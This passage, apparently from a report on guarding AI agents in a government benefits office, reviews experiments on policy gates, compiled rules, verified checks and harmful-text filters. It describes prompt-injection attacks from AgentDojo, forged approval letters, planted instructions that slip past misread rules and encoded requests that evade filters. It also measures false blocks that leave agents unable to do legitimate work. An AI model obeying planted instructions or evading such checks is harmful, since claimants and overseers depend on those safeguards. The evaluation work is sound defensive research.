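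*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared three ways of applying the same policy. The first used explicit logic rules and a solver that works out from them whether to allow an action. The second was ordinary hand-written code, and the third was a language model, gpt-oss-120b, with the policy in its prompt. All three received the same prepared facts, such as what data a tool reads and whether it contacts an outside service.

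The experiments covered 20 scenarios, 12 with a single action and 8 with several steps. In one example, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, an outside service for software teams. Each step is allowed by itself, but together they could send the records outside, so the policy forbids the combination. With the full policy, all three versions decided every scenario correctly.

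The versions did worse when the researchers took parts of the policy away:

| Version | Correct decisions | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three, full policy | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model without explicit rules | 15 of 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Hand-written code without rules on combinations | 16 of 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Hand-written code, simplified further | 12 of 20 | 6 | 2 |

The published scores imply that 14 of the scenarios were violations and 6 were legitimate. The language model without explicit rules therefore blocked 4 of the 6 legitimate scenarios. It made 15 correct decisions, only one more than it would have made by blocking everything.

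The experiment gives no evidence that logic rules are more accurate than a language model when both have a complete policy and correct facts. It does show how much accuracy depends on writing out the policy. An office that gave a language model a list of facts and asked it to "be careful with personal data" would get a score closer to 15 than to 20. Explicit rules are still easier to audit, but Ravindran and Deochake stress that a consistent answer can be wrong. They designed the scenarios and the rules together, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that the software does what they intended.

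Deciding whether to admit a new tool was harder. The researchers collected eight legitimate tools and eight malicious counterparts with the same descriptions. Using evidence from the descriptions, system activity and trial runs, all three versions of the check rejected six of the malicious tools and none of the legitimate ones. The logic rules gave restricted access to the other two malicious tools and to all eight legitimate ones.

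Reading the tools' source code improved detection but also led to more false rejections. The logic rules and the language model each rejected seven of the eight malicious tools and two legitimate ones, while the hand-written code rejected all eight and five legitimate ones. Some useful tools have the same powers as harmful ones. For example, a program that can run commands on a computer looks dangerous in its source code even if an administrator needs it for ordinary work.

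### What the tests show about government

These experiments support using gates where a rule depends on reliable facts and the tool doesn't already enforce it. Rules 1 and 2 in the benefits office depend on reliable facts, and the office's tools might well not enforce them. But the size of the improvement in an airline test doesn't predict the improvement in a benefits office, which has different rules, records and people.

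Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, set out what a benchmark would need to be informative for public bodies. They derived their criteria from research on public administration and automation:

- The test should contain meaningful tasks and link them into a process, so that a mistake in one affects the next.
- The tasks, data and tools should be realistic, and the mix of tasks should reflect the actual work.
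- The work should occur in the public sector or be subject to the same requirements.
- The results should include the cost of running the agent.
- The results should include a measure of fairness between groups of people.

They then searched a preprint server and major machine-learning conferences for papers on agent benchmarks and found about 1,300. They used a language model to label the papers against the criteria. To check and improve the model's instructions, the researchers labelled 54 papers themselves, two people per paper, and revised the definitions over three rounds.

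None of the benchmarks met all the criteria. About 21 per cent of the papers reported cost and 1.9 per cent reported fairness, and only one paper reported both. Eight benchmarks tested a linked process specific to the public sector, in fields such as court decisions, climate finance, logistics and security, but none of the eight covered the processing of benefits claims.

The labels were more reliable for some criteria than for others. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, agreement between the language model and the experts was 1.00 for cost and 0.79 for fairness, but only 0.29 for whether a benchmark tested a linked process. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that their conclusion holds because the model generally labelled papers as meeting the criteria more readily than the experts did. For public-sector relevance, however, it accepted only 15 per cent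 of the papers in the comparison, while the experts accepted 24 per cent, so the review may have missed some government benchmarks. The main finding still holds, because a complete benchmark would have to report both cost and fairness, and the only paper to do so tests multilingual web browsing.

More public-sector benchmarks have appeared since that review, including *MÖVE* (2026), which tests language models for the German public sector. A benchmark that evaluates a guardrail on actions also needs an agent that can read and change records.

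The tests of gates fall short of the criteria in similar ways. Yao and colleagues chose shops and airlines partly because the data and policies were easy to create, and left tax and legal work for later. Reddy, Naik, Ravindran and their colleagues all report overall results without comparing groups of people. The closest evidence on fairness comes from a telephone-support version of τ²-Bench, in which Barres and colleagues gave some simulated customers a personality. Agents tended to do better with a 41-year-old office administrator who was comfortable with her phone than with a 64-year-old retired librarian who found technology confusing. Many people who claim benefits could have similar difficulties with technology.

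### What a government test would need

A test for the benefits office could start with whole cases, from the claimant's letter to the office's reply. Some letters should be in Polish or leave out the claim number, and some cases should move to another officer halfway through. The test should include requests that could lead the agent to break a rule, such as a letter claiming that the second officer has already approved a new account. It should also include legitimate requests that look suspicious, such as one from a claimant who changes banks twice in a month, because a test with only violations can't reveal false blocks.

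The scoring has to cover each tool call as well as the final database. For rule 1, the test would compare every file the agent opened with the officer's caseload at the time. For rule 2, it would check that the confirmation and approval came before the change. Experienced officers would have to judge the hardship decisions under rule 4, and where they disagree, the scoring shouldn't treat a single answer as the correct one.

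The office should count misses and false blocks separately for each rule, since an average could hide another case like the baggage gate. It should also compare them between groups, such as claimants who write in English and those who don't, because a gate can apply the same code to everyone and still block one group more often. For example, if claimants could confirm a new account only through a mobile app, people without smartphones would fail that check even if their requests were genuine.

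Cost should include both computing and the time officers spend reviewing referred calls. The office could then compare the total with the harm the gate prevents, and with the cost of putting the rule in the prompt or removing the agent's permission to make the change.

The test should include failures of the gates. Testers could switch off the approvals database, return an out-of-date caseload or crash a gate, and see which actions still go through. They should then fix the rules and run a new set of cases that the programmers have never seen. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 violations gets past the checks, the office would need to test about 300 independent violations and catch every one. Running the same forged letter 300 times wouldn't count, because a gate would produce the same result each time.

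Real case files would make a realistic benchmark, but the office can't publish them because they contain the medical and financial details that the rules protect. It could instead run closed cases in an isolated copy of its systems and publish the error rates, along with invented cases that other offices could use. Outsiders could check the method on the invented cases, but they would have to trust the office's figures for the real ones unless an independent auditor had access to the files.

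## Experiments with checks generated from written policy

In the airline experiments, programmers wrote the gates by reading the policy and coding each rule. An agency with hundreds of pages of guidance would have to do this for every rule, and again whenever the guidance changed. A language model could instead translate the policy into ordinary code once per version, and that code would check every tool call. But if the model mistranslated a rule, the code would apply the mistake consistently.

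Researchers have tried this on policies for simulated airlines, shops and hospital databases, but not on a government body's own rules.

### Four passes from a sentence to a rule

The most detailed measurements come from Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, a preprint by staff of the company Corners, which has not released the software. NOMOS is a compiler, a program that translates one language into another. It works in four passes:

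1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses and notes which section each one came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model reads each clause and proposes rules that block certain tools under a certain condition. It has to pick the condition from a fixed list. The compiler runs this pass five times, because the model's answers vary.
3. **Resolve.** Ordinary code compares each proposed rule with the list of tools, then repairs or rejects any rule that could not work. It also drops rules that too few of the five runs proposed.
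4. **Materialize.** Code writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

For example, the airline's policy says "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". The model turned this into a rule that blocks the tool for changing a reservation's flights whenever the cabin is basic economy.

NOMOS still relies on people to prepare the list of conditions for each kind of work, along with tables that show which tools can satisfy a condition and which fields it reads. The airline's policy allows a cancellation on any of four grounds, but the code that tests them already existed, and the model only had to choose a ready-made condition named `cancellation_ineligible`. In the benefits office, a programmer would still have to write the condition "a second officer has approved this account", and the model would only attach it to the right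 tool.

A rule is either a prohibition, which blocks a call while its condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks the call until its condition holds. Only a precondition blocks the call when a fact is missing, as with the two ways of writing the benefits office's caseload rule. The compiler therefore generally writes confirmations and authorisations as preconditions. The facts come only from tool results and the user's messages, not from the agent's claims.

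### Rules that could not work

The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool before authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have continued past that step. NOMOS removed those two tools from the rule and left the rest in place.

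Yu and colleagues found other defects of this kind. One proposed rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent used any of eight read-only airline tools, so the agent would have needed permission to look up a flight's status. Other rules tested a field the tool doesn't have, or depended on a condition no tool could satisfy. NOMOS finds all of these by comparing names in the rule with names in the tool list and its tables, so this pass needs no language model.

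| | Airline | Shop |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rules proposed over five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Rejected: covered every tool and could not be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Rejected: tested a field the tool lacks | 8 | 0 |
| Rejected: no tool could satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| Rejected: too few runs proposed it | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Enforced | 10 | 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from removing duplicates, since five runs over one policy produce many copies of the same rule. NOMOS repaired or rejected 29 of the 79 airline proposals (37 per cent) and 7 of the 53 shop proposals (13 per cent) for structural defects.

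In a separate extraction, Yu and colleagues switched the checks off to see what would get through. The compiler produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not work, and 5 shop rules, 3 of which could not work. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake. One of its rules required authentication before any of the airline's 14 tools could run, although the airline has no authentication tool.

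Staff would quickly notice a rule like that, but a rule that never blocks anything is harder to spot. In a later test, a rule against writing to unknown people looked for a field called `recipient`, but the email tool's field was called `recipients`, so the rule blocked nothing and produced no error. NOMOS needed an extra check to find the problem.

The compiler examines each rule separately, so it can miss two rules that block each other. Suppose one rule at the benefits office required an agent to open the case file before asking the claimant to confirm a new account, and another required the confirmation before the agent opened the file. Either rule could work by itself, but together they would stop every account change. Yu and colleagues built a pair of rules like this, and NOMOS loaded them without reporting a problem.

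### Replaying old conversations

A rule can pass all these checks and still misstate the policy. A telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

To find such mistakes, NOMOS replays its rules over recorded conversations from an agent that had no gates. For each rule and tool, it counts how many calls the rule would have refused in conversations that ended successfully. The reversed rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition also applied to the tool for resuming a phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The fix was therefore to remove the rule from the payment request tool and keep it on the tool for resuming a line.

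NOMOS flags a rule if it refuses at least 90 per cent of such calls. No airline or shop rule reached that level, though the confirmation rule refused 5 of the 6 bookings. A good rule can also have a high refusal rate, because an agent can complete a task while breaking the policy.

Replay also missed a real mistake in the basic-economy rule. Another clause of the airline's policy lets any passenger change cabin if the flights stay the same. One tool handles both cabin and flight changes, so the rule blocked both. In successful conversations, all 15 of the rule's refusals were of attempts to change only the cabin. Yu and colleagues identify four of these as false blocks. The other 11 attempts may have broken other parts of the policy.

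Moreover, replay can only reveal rules that are too strict. A rule that is too weak refuses very little legitimate work, so it looks excellent. The benefits office would also need past work to replay. If it had never used an agent, it could try the rules on changes its officers made last year, but it would then have to work out whether each refusal showed a bad rule or an officer's mistake.

### Results for the airline and the shop

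Yu and colleagues tested the compiled rules on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench. A fairly small open model, Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, acted as both agent and customer. The researchers counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, so that the gates were not judged by the same rules they enforced.

| | Airline, no gates | Airline, gates | Shop, no gates | Shop, gates |
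|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Calls that changed data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Of these, violations | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Rate if one confirmation covers several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The airline agent made a third as many changes with the gates on as with them off. It attempted almost as many, but the gates blocked 226 attempts. An agent that rarely acts will break few rules, so the share of tasks completed also matters. That share rose by 8 points, though this could be due to chance.

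This second measure can also mislead, because an agent can complete some tasks by changing nothing. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested another kind of check on the same 50 airline tasks and counted 24 in which the correct outcome is a refusal. An agent that never changed anything could therefore complete up to 48 per cent of the tasks. When Yu and colleagues repeated the airline test with a different model, Llama 3.3, the gates cut the agent's changes from 413 to 28 over 250 conversations. Its completion rate rose from 23 to 47 per cent, but much of that gain could have come from inactivity.

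The shop results are better evidence that the gates were selective. The agent made nearly as many changes as before, but its violations fell from 188 to 40, and the small drop in completed tasks could be due to chance.

The size of the improvement depends on how one reads a sentence in both policies that requires the agent to list the details of an action and get an explicit "yes" before updating the database. The gates apply a strict reading, in which every change needs its own "yes". If a customer can instead approve several announced changes at once, many of the original violations disappear, and the shop's gain in tasks completed without a violation shrinks from 7 points to less than 1. An agency would have to decide which reading it intends before compiling a rule like this, since the policy's author may never have considered the question.

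Of the 40 remaining shop violations, 21 involved two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules. One clause covers where refunds may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself. The compiler proposed rules from only 8 of the 12 sections in the shop policy and 6 of the 8 in the airline policy.

The hand-written rules for counting violations had also failed to cover the same two shop clauses properly. Yu and colleagues corrected the rules after an audit, which raised the shop's measured violation rate with gates from 3.3 to 6.9 per cent. For the audit, they asked a commercial language model to judge a sample of 160 changes. It agreed with the hand-written rules about half the time, which is no better than chance. The researchers checked 77 disagreements against the transcripts and attributed 30 to factual mistakes by the model, 43 to differences of interpretation (mostly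 about confirmation) and 3 to errors in the hand-written rules, leaving 1 unresolved. More than half of the disagreements therefore came from wording that can be translated in more than one way.

### Prompt injection and the cost to ordinary work

AgentDojo, the prompt-injection test that Palumbo and colleagues also used for FORGE, combines ordinary tasks with attackers' goals in four simulated settings. It scores whether the attack succeeds and whether the user's task is completed. It has no written policy to compile into checks, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page of rules for each setting. They acknowledge that several clauses for the messaging, travel and office settings name what the attacks target, which makes those results less independent than the airline and shop results.

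| Setting | Successful attacks, no gates | Successful attacks, gates | Ordinary tasks, no gates | Ordinary tasks, gates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Team messaging | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The zero for banking excludes the 2.8 per cent of attacked trials in which the agent followed a planted instruction to pay somebody already in the account's history. The policy allowed such payments, and AgentDojo did not count them as successful attacks.

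The effect on ordinary work varied widely. The losses in banking and travel could be due to chance, but the gates made the messaging agent almost useless. The main rules allowed an agent to write only to people, channels or addresses that the user had named. Messaging tasks often involve something the agent finds by reading, such as a link that a colleague has posted, and the rules cannot distinguish legitimate content from planted content.

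In the benefits office, a rule that accepted only bank accounts the officer had named would block almost every change of account, because the new number comes in the claimant's letter. Rule 2 avoids this because its gate looks up the number in the office's own tables.

### Proving that the code meets its specification

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the whole check as a Python program instead of choosing from a list of conditions. The model also writes formal constraints that the program must satisfy. The system prompts the user to clarify anything ambiguous, runs automatically generated tests, and then passes the program to Nagini, software that tries to prove properties of Python code. If the proof fails, the model uses the error to revise its work.

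The statement to prove has the form

{precondition} program {postcondition}

which means that if the precondition is true before the program runs, the postcondition will be true afterwards. For rule 1 in the benefits office, the postcondition might be "if the answer is 'allow', the claim is on this officer's caseload". A successful proof covers every possible input that meets the precondition, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone thought to try.

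The proof doesn't establish that the constraints match the policy. The model might misread rule 2 and require only that the claimant had confirmed an account, even if it wasn't the one in the proposed change. If the model then wrote a program with the same fault, Nagini would correctly prove that the program met the constraints. Miculicich and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on a person checking the constraints. When no user is available to answer its questions, the system chooses the most plausible interpretation itself.

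The check has another weak point when the agent is running. A language model reads the agent's request and surrounding information and fills in the values the program needs, such as a claim number. The same request could produce different values at different times, so the complete check is a filter even though the code inside it is proven.

VeriGuard reduced successful attacks to zero on a security benchmark with each of four language models. A simpler guardrail, which gave a language model the same information and asked it whether an agent's action complied, did the same. However, VeriGuard interfered less with agents' tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 63 per cent of their tasks under VeriGuard and 40 per cent under the simpler guardrail. Attacks had already fallen to zero before Miculicich and colleagues added the formal proof, so this experiment cannot show how much protection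 the proof provides.

In the test most like government work, an agent answering questions about hospital records had to refuse any that needed data closed to the user's role. VeriGuard decided every case correctly with all three models tested, while an earlier study's hard-coded rules had been right in 81 per cent of cases. A second test restricted what certain users could do on websites. With GPT-4o, 9 per cent of the actions VeriGuard blocked in that test should have been allowed. Access by role resembles rule 1, but a benefits officer's caseload can change in a day, whereas a role may stay the same for years.

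### A language model with a checklist

PolicyGuard uses a language model to decide whether to allow each change an agent proposes to data. Before the agent starts work, a model turns the policy into a checklist for every tool that changes data. Whenever the agent proposes a change, PolicyGuard makes another call to a model, which reads the conversation, the original policy and the checklist, then allows the change or blocks it with advice on what to do next.

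Kang and colleagues argue that much of a policy concerns the conversation, such as whether the agent offered insurance or the customer agreed to the final price. They found 43 separate requirements in the airline's policy and judged that 29 depended on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. A check given only the proposed tool call can't evaluate those 29. In one test, when they hid the conversation from the checking model, it let no changes through in the 104 trials where the task required one.

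With the full check, the share of airline tasks that agents completed in all four trials rose from 46 to 58 per cent for GPT 5.4, from 72 to 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48 to 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three agents passed every task that called for a refusal. The result did not hold for telephone support, where GPT 5.4 succeeded consistently on only 9 of 88 such tasks, compared with 8 without the check.

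Kang and colleagues also compared the airline checklist with the policy by hand. It covered 34 of the 43 requirements exactly and 8 partly. It left out a ban on changing cabin after the passenger has taken one of the flights. It also allowed some passengers three free bags instead of four. Of its 48 items, 5 were requirements that are not in the policy.

The checking model can sometimes correct such errors because it is also given the original policy, but it can also add new ones. In one case, it rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the customer had not replied with the single word "yes". The agent completed that task in all four trials without PolicyGuard and in only one with it. In another case, the model accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a payment, although the balance was too low. The airline's tool caught that mistake.

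PolicyGuard is also slower than a gate. It added between 13 and 45 seconds to the average task, depending on the model. Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard to compare with NOMOS and found no significant difference in tasks completed, but conversations with it took 74 per cent longer. NOMOS is their own product, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

### Where a misread clause survives

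Each system gives a different assurance, and none of them guarantees that the translation is right.

| System | What decides on a tool call | What it guarantees | Where a misread clause can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Ordinary code | The same facts give the same decision, and no single rule has one of the listed defects | In the condition the model chose, in the code behind that condition, or in a clause with no rule |
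| VeriGuard | Generated code, using values supplied by a language model | The code meets its formal constraints | In the constraints or the supplied values |
| PolicyGuard | A language model | Nothing; in Kang and colleagues' words, it "raises but does not guarantee" compliance | In the checklist or the model's own reading of the policy |

NOMOS would find no structural fault in the version of rule 2 that accepts confirmation of any account, and replay would show that this version never blocked a confirmed change. VeriGuard could prove that the program enforced the weaker rule. PolicyGuard's model might detect the difference when it reread the policy, but it might not do so every time.

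In a similar case from the AgentDojo tests, the travel policy allowed a calendar entry only if the user had asked for that event, but the compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change. As a result, one planted instruction succeeded. When the same model compiled the policy another time, it produced a rule that would have blocked the instruction.

### From an airline's policy to a statute

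The airline's whole policy is contained in one 167-line document. A benefits rule can be harder to turn into checks, both because it may depend on an Act, several sets of regulations and internal guidance, and because of open-ended terms such as "undue hardship".

The mistake in the airline's basic-economy rule came from overlooking an exception, a permission in another clause. Legislation can nest exceptions several levels deep. For example, one section might require the office to recover every overpayment, another might exempt overpayments caused by official error, and a regulation might remove the exemption if the claimant should have noticed the error. A compiler that works clause by clause could easily produce a rule from the first section alone. NOMOS's rules can only block calls, so an exception written as a separate rule would have no effect. It has to go inside the condition of the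 rule it qualifies.

Cross-references create a different problem, because a section may use the word "partner" and leave the definition to another Act. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how a language model from January 2024 translated several short statements into code. In one case, the code worked, but the model had written a definition into the rule that used it. That does little harm in a single rule, but if an office copied its definition of "partner" into 30 rules, a change in the law would require 30 corrections, and missing one would leave two definitions in use.

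An amendment may apply only to claims made after a certain date, so the gate also has to choose the version of a rule by the date of the claim, not the date of the tool call. NOMOS helps somewhat by storing the source sentence with each rule, which lets an official find the rules that an amendment affects. But the two compilations of the travel policy suggest that running the compiler again could also change rules whose source text had not changed, so the office would have to compare the old and new rules line by line before using them.

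The most worrying errors in the Wolfram experiment involved three statements for which the model produced code that ran and looked plausible but had the wrong meaning. These errors came to light only during the preparation of the paper, whereas code that called an invented function failed at once. The experiment tested only a handful of statements on an old model, so it can't establish an error rate. According to the paper, newer models should translate better, but their translations would still need to be checked before they could be trusted.

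*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends that the model propose translations and people check them against test cases that can run as code. Someone who knows the law has to supply the correct answers, and the cases have to distinguish the intended rule from similar but incorrect versions. For rule 2, one test should propose an account other than the one the claimant confirmed. The overpayment rules need a case for each exception and each limit on an exception, including claims from just before and just after an amendment took effect.

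## Tests of classifiers and language models used as filters

Code generated from a written policy could not fully enforce rule 3, on medical details, so the benefits office still needs a filter for it. Researchers have tested many filters on insults, threats and other harmful text, but have done much less testing on the actions of AI agents.

### How a filter reaches a decision

Most filters work in two steps. A model gives the text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and ordinary code compares the score with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks a letter that scores 0.62 and passes one that scores 0.41. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would block both, so the choice of threshold sets the balance between misses and false blocks.

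A small classifier calculates the score directly, but some filters are language models that write a verdict. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, starts its output with "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) gets a score from the probability that the model assigned to that word. If the model wrote "unsafe" with a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8, and if it wrote "safe" with the same probability, the score is 0.2. A score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that four in five texts with that score break the rule, so an office has to choose its threshold by testing.

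Developers can also use a general-purpose language model to estimate the risk of a policy violation. Ray asked a model how likely a proposed action was to violate a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, and divided the answer by 100. If the model refused or gave an unreadable answer, the code recorded a neutral 0.5. With that default, a filter that blocks at 0.5 would fail closed and stop the action, while one that blocks at 0.7 would fail open and let it through.

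### LionGuard 2 in Singapore

GovTech, the agency behind the ARC framework, built a filter called LionGuard 2 with researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter was then running on AI Guardian, a platform for government developers. LionGuard 2 can check a user's message before a language model receives it and the model's reply before the user sees it. It classifies text, so it does not determine whether a tool call is allowed.

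LionGuard 2 first sends the text to an OpenAI model that converts it into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. A small classifier then uses those numbers to produce one score for whether the text is unsafe overall and further scores for six categories: hateful content, sexual content, self-harm, insults, violence and misconduct. Some categories have two levels, such as discriminatory remarks and hate speech within hateful content, and the score for the more serious level can never exceed the score for the milder one.

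The overall score and the category scores disagreed on about 4 per cent of examples. A department that uses both has to decide which to follow when they disagree.

The developers train only the classifier, which takes up 3.2 megabytes and retrains in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. In a pilot, this approach did about as well on their test set as a retrained Llama Guard 3, which needed 16 hours on a specialised chip. But if OpenAI changes the embedding model, the developers may have to retrain and retest the classifier. In the benefits office, using an outside embedding service would also break rule 3, because the service would receive every letter the filter checked.

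### Training data and labels

The training set contains 26,207 texts. Of these, 20,333 are comments from Singaporean online forums, 3,776 come from public English datasets, and 2,098 are forum comments that a language model rewrote as questions to a chatbot. Many of the local texts are in Singlish, which mixes English with words from Chinese, Malay and other languages.

Tan and colleagues compared the judgements of six language models with those of six people, then had the three models that agreed best with the people label every text. They discarded any text on which the three models disagreed, because this gave better results than a majority vote.

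This method is cheap, but it removes many of the borderline cases that come up when a filter is in use. The researchers' own test set comes from the same labelled collection, so a score on it partly measures agreement with three language models.

Local data made a large difference. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average score of 80.3 on the measure described below, compared with 45.3 for public English datasets alone. Using both raised the score slightly, to 81.5.

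### What the F1 score measures

Tan and colleagues report their results as F1 scores, which combine precision with recall, the share of violations that a filter catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The invented check in the benefits office had a precision of 60 per cent and caught 75 per cent of violations, so its F1 score was 67 out of 100. The table compares LionGuard 2 with other filters on the researchers' own test set and on three Tamil test sets. A dash means the filter does not support Tamil.

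| Filter | Own test set | Tamil, RabakBench | Tamil, SGHateCheck | Tamil, third set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LionGuard 2 | 77.0 | 66.6 | 64.5 | 71.5 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 57.1 | – | – | – |
| OpenAI Moderation | 54.7 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 53.8 | 48.7 | 75.3 | 30.1 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 36.8 | 73.4 | 63.5 | 71.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.1 | 47.3 | 72.1 | 87.6 |
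| Llama Guard 4 | 26.5 | 73.0 | 58.8 | 77.9 |

LionGuard 2 leads by 20 points on the first test, but that test uses GovTech's own definition of harm. The other companies built their filters around different categories, which the researchers matched to GovTech's as well as they could. The result is good evidence that LionGuard 2 suits GovTech's purpose, but weaker evidence that it is a better filter in general. It also came first on two of four public English tests, but those two contain only unsafe prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100.

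Filters with the same F1 score can also differ in which kind of error they make more often. A score of 77 could come from a filter that catches 65 per cent of violations with 95 per cent precision, or from one that catches 95 per cent with 65 per cent precision. The first would let through seven times as many violations as the second.

### Tamil and personal data

On each Tamil test, at least one other filter beat LionGuard 2, whose training data contained no texts written only in Tamil. A version trained on Singlish alone scored 51 on the Tamil part of RabakBench, but the score fell to 23 when the researchers added machine translations in Malay and Tamil to the training data. They suspect that the translations lost the context of offensive remarks or made them milder.

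The benefits office could have the same problem with its claimant who writes in Polish. If most letters are in English, a filter could fail badly on Polish ones and still have a good average score, so the office would need to score each language separately.

The comparison also counted only LionGuard 2's six categories of harm and ignored predictions about other categories, such as personal information or medical advice. The F1 scores therefore do not measure how well a filter would enforce rule 3. An office that used LionGuard 2 to enforce that rule might block an insulting letter but still send a polite one that contained a diagnosis. Tan and colleagues recommend human oversight in high-stakes settings even for the harms LionGuard 2 covers.

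### Filters that speak the language but miss the meaning

A filter that supports a language can still misjudge local usage. Chu and colleagues, at the research arm of a Taiwanese telephone company, retrained Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 prompts from Taiwan to create TWGuard. They then tested both filters on 665 other prompts.

| Filter | Unsafe prompts missed | Safe prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
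| Llama Guard 3 | 58 of 133 (44%) | 14 of 532 (2.6%) |
| TWGuard | 8 of 133 (6%) | 1 of 532 (0.2%) |

About 69 per cent of the unsafe prompts that Llama Guard 3 missed used a style of question common on Taiwanese internet forums. They looked like requests for gossip but invited insults or hid a harmful request. Another filter, Qwen3Guard, was trained on roughly 107,000 Mandarin prompts, but in its stricter setting it wrongly flagged 21 safe prompts, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. A government office that used such a filter might block a citizen's letter just for discussing politics.

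TWGuard would probably raise false alarms more often in use than its single false alarm in the test suggests. The researchers took the safe prompts from texts that other filters had rated as low in toxicity, so few of them looked dangerous. Even without this bias, one error in 532 is consistent with a true rate of about 1 per cent.

The method needs little local data, which is the more useful finding for a small office. A version trained on 1,078 prompts missed 2.3 per cent of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of the safe ones.

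*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 filters on harmful text in English and Chinese. The filters were tested on users' prompts, the reasoning that a language model writes before answering, and the final answers. The average F1 scores were 75.8 for prompts, 66.3 for reasoning and 70.5 for answers. An office that uses a filter to monitor an agent's written reasoning should therefore expect more errors than the filter's score on prompts suggests.

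The filters also made different kinds of error. Google's ShieldGemma models blocked much of the safe text, while Llama Guard 4 mostly erred by letting unsafe text through. PolyGuard-8B had the best balance on prompts, missing 9.6 per cent of unsafe ones and wrongly flagging 9.1 per cent of safe ones. Three language models supplied most of the labels by majority vote, so these rates also depend on how those models classified the text.

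Four of the filters explain their decisions, and Wu and colleagues compared the passages these filters cited with the evidence marked in the annotated text. The overlap score never reached 15 out of 100. If such a filter held back a letter in the benefits office, the officer would have to read the whole letter to find the problem rather than rely on the filter's explanation. Determined attackers lower the scores of filters like these, for example by encoding a harmful request so that the filter misses it.

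### Harmful words and forbidden actions

A forbidden action may involve no harmful words. The instruction "Change the bank account on claim 2207 to the one ending 9035" is polite, and it breaks rule 2 only because the claimant never confirmed that account. A claimant might also write an abusive letter that the agent is entitled to read. A filter trained on harmful text could pass the instruction and block the letter.

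Ray measured this difference with Llama Guard 3. On a set of 60 invented tool calls, it flagged 85 per cent of the violations and wrongly blocked 9 per cent of the legitimate calls. On material from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection test, it flagged 54 per cent of the attackers' goals and wrongly blocked 10 per cent of the users' tasks. Ray concludes that training a filter on harmful content only partly prepares it to detect an agent's policy violations.

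Both samples are small. In the AgentDojo test, the filter caught 19 of 35 goals, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 38 to 70 per cent. The goals were also written instructions, like those an attacker might plant in an email, rather than the tool calls an agent would make in response.

Whether an action is forbidden can also depend on who asked for it. In another experiment, Ray took 123 tool calls and wrote two versions of each. The call and the instruction behind it were identical in both, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted text in the other. A filter given only the call would have to give both versions the same score.

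When the filter also received the source of the instruction, a language model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, did not distinguish the two versions in any pair. An office therefore has to record the source of each instruction, pass it to the filter, and test whether the filter uses it.

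The same model can also behave very differently on different tests. Ray set thresholds for the 7-billion-parameter model, aiming to miss at most 10 per cent of violations. The model wrongly blocked 3 per cent of legitimate actions in the invented set, but 94 per cent on another test, InjecAgent. InjecAgent had only 17 legitimate instructions, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the difference is still very large.

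### One hundred thousand tool calls

If a government service's agents made 100,000 tool calls, of which 100 broke a rule, and Llama Guard 3 performed as well as it did on Ray's invented calls, it would catch 85 violations and miss 15. It would also wrongly block 9 per cent of the 99,900 legitimate calls, or about 8,990. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the calls it blocked would be violations.

Precision rises as violations become commoner:

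| Violations in 100,000 calls | Caught | Missed | False blocks | Precision |
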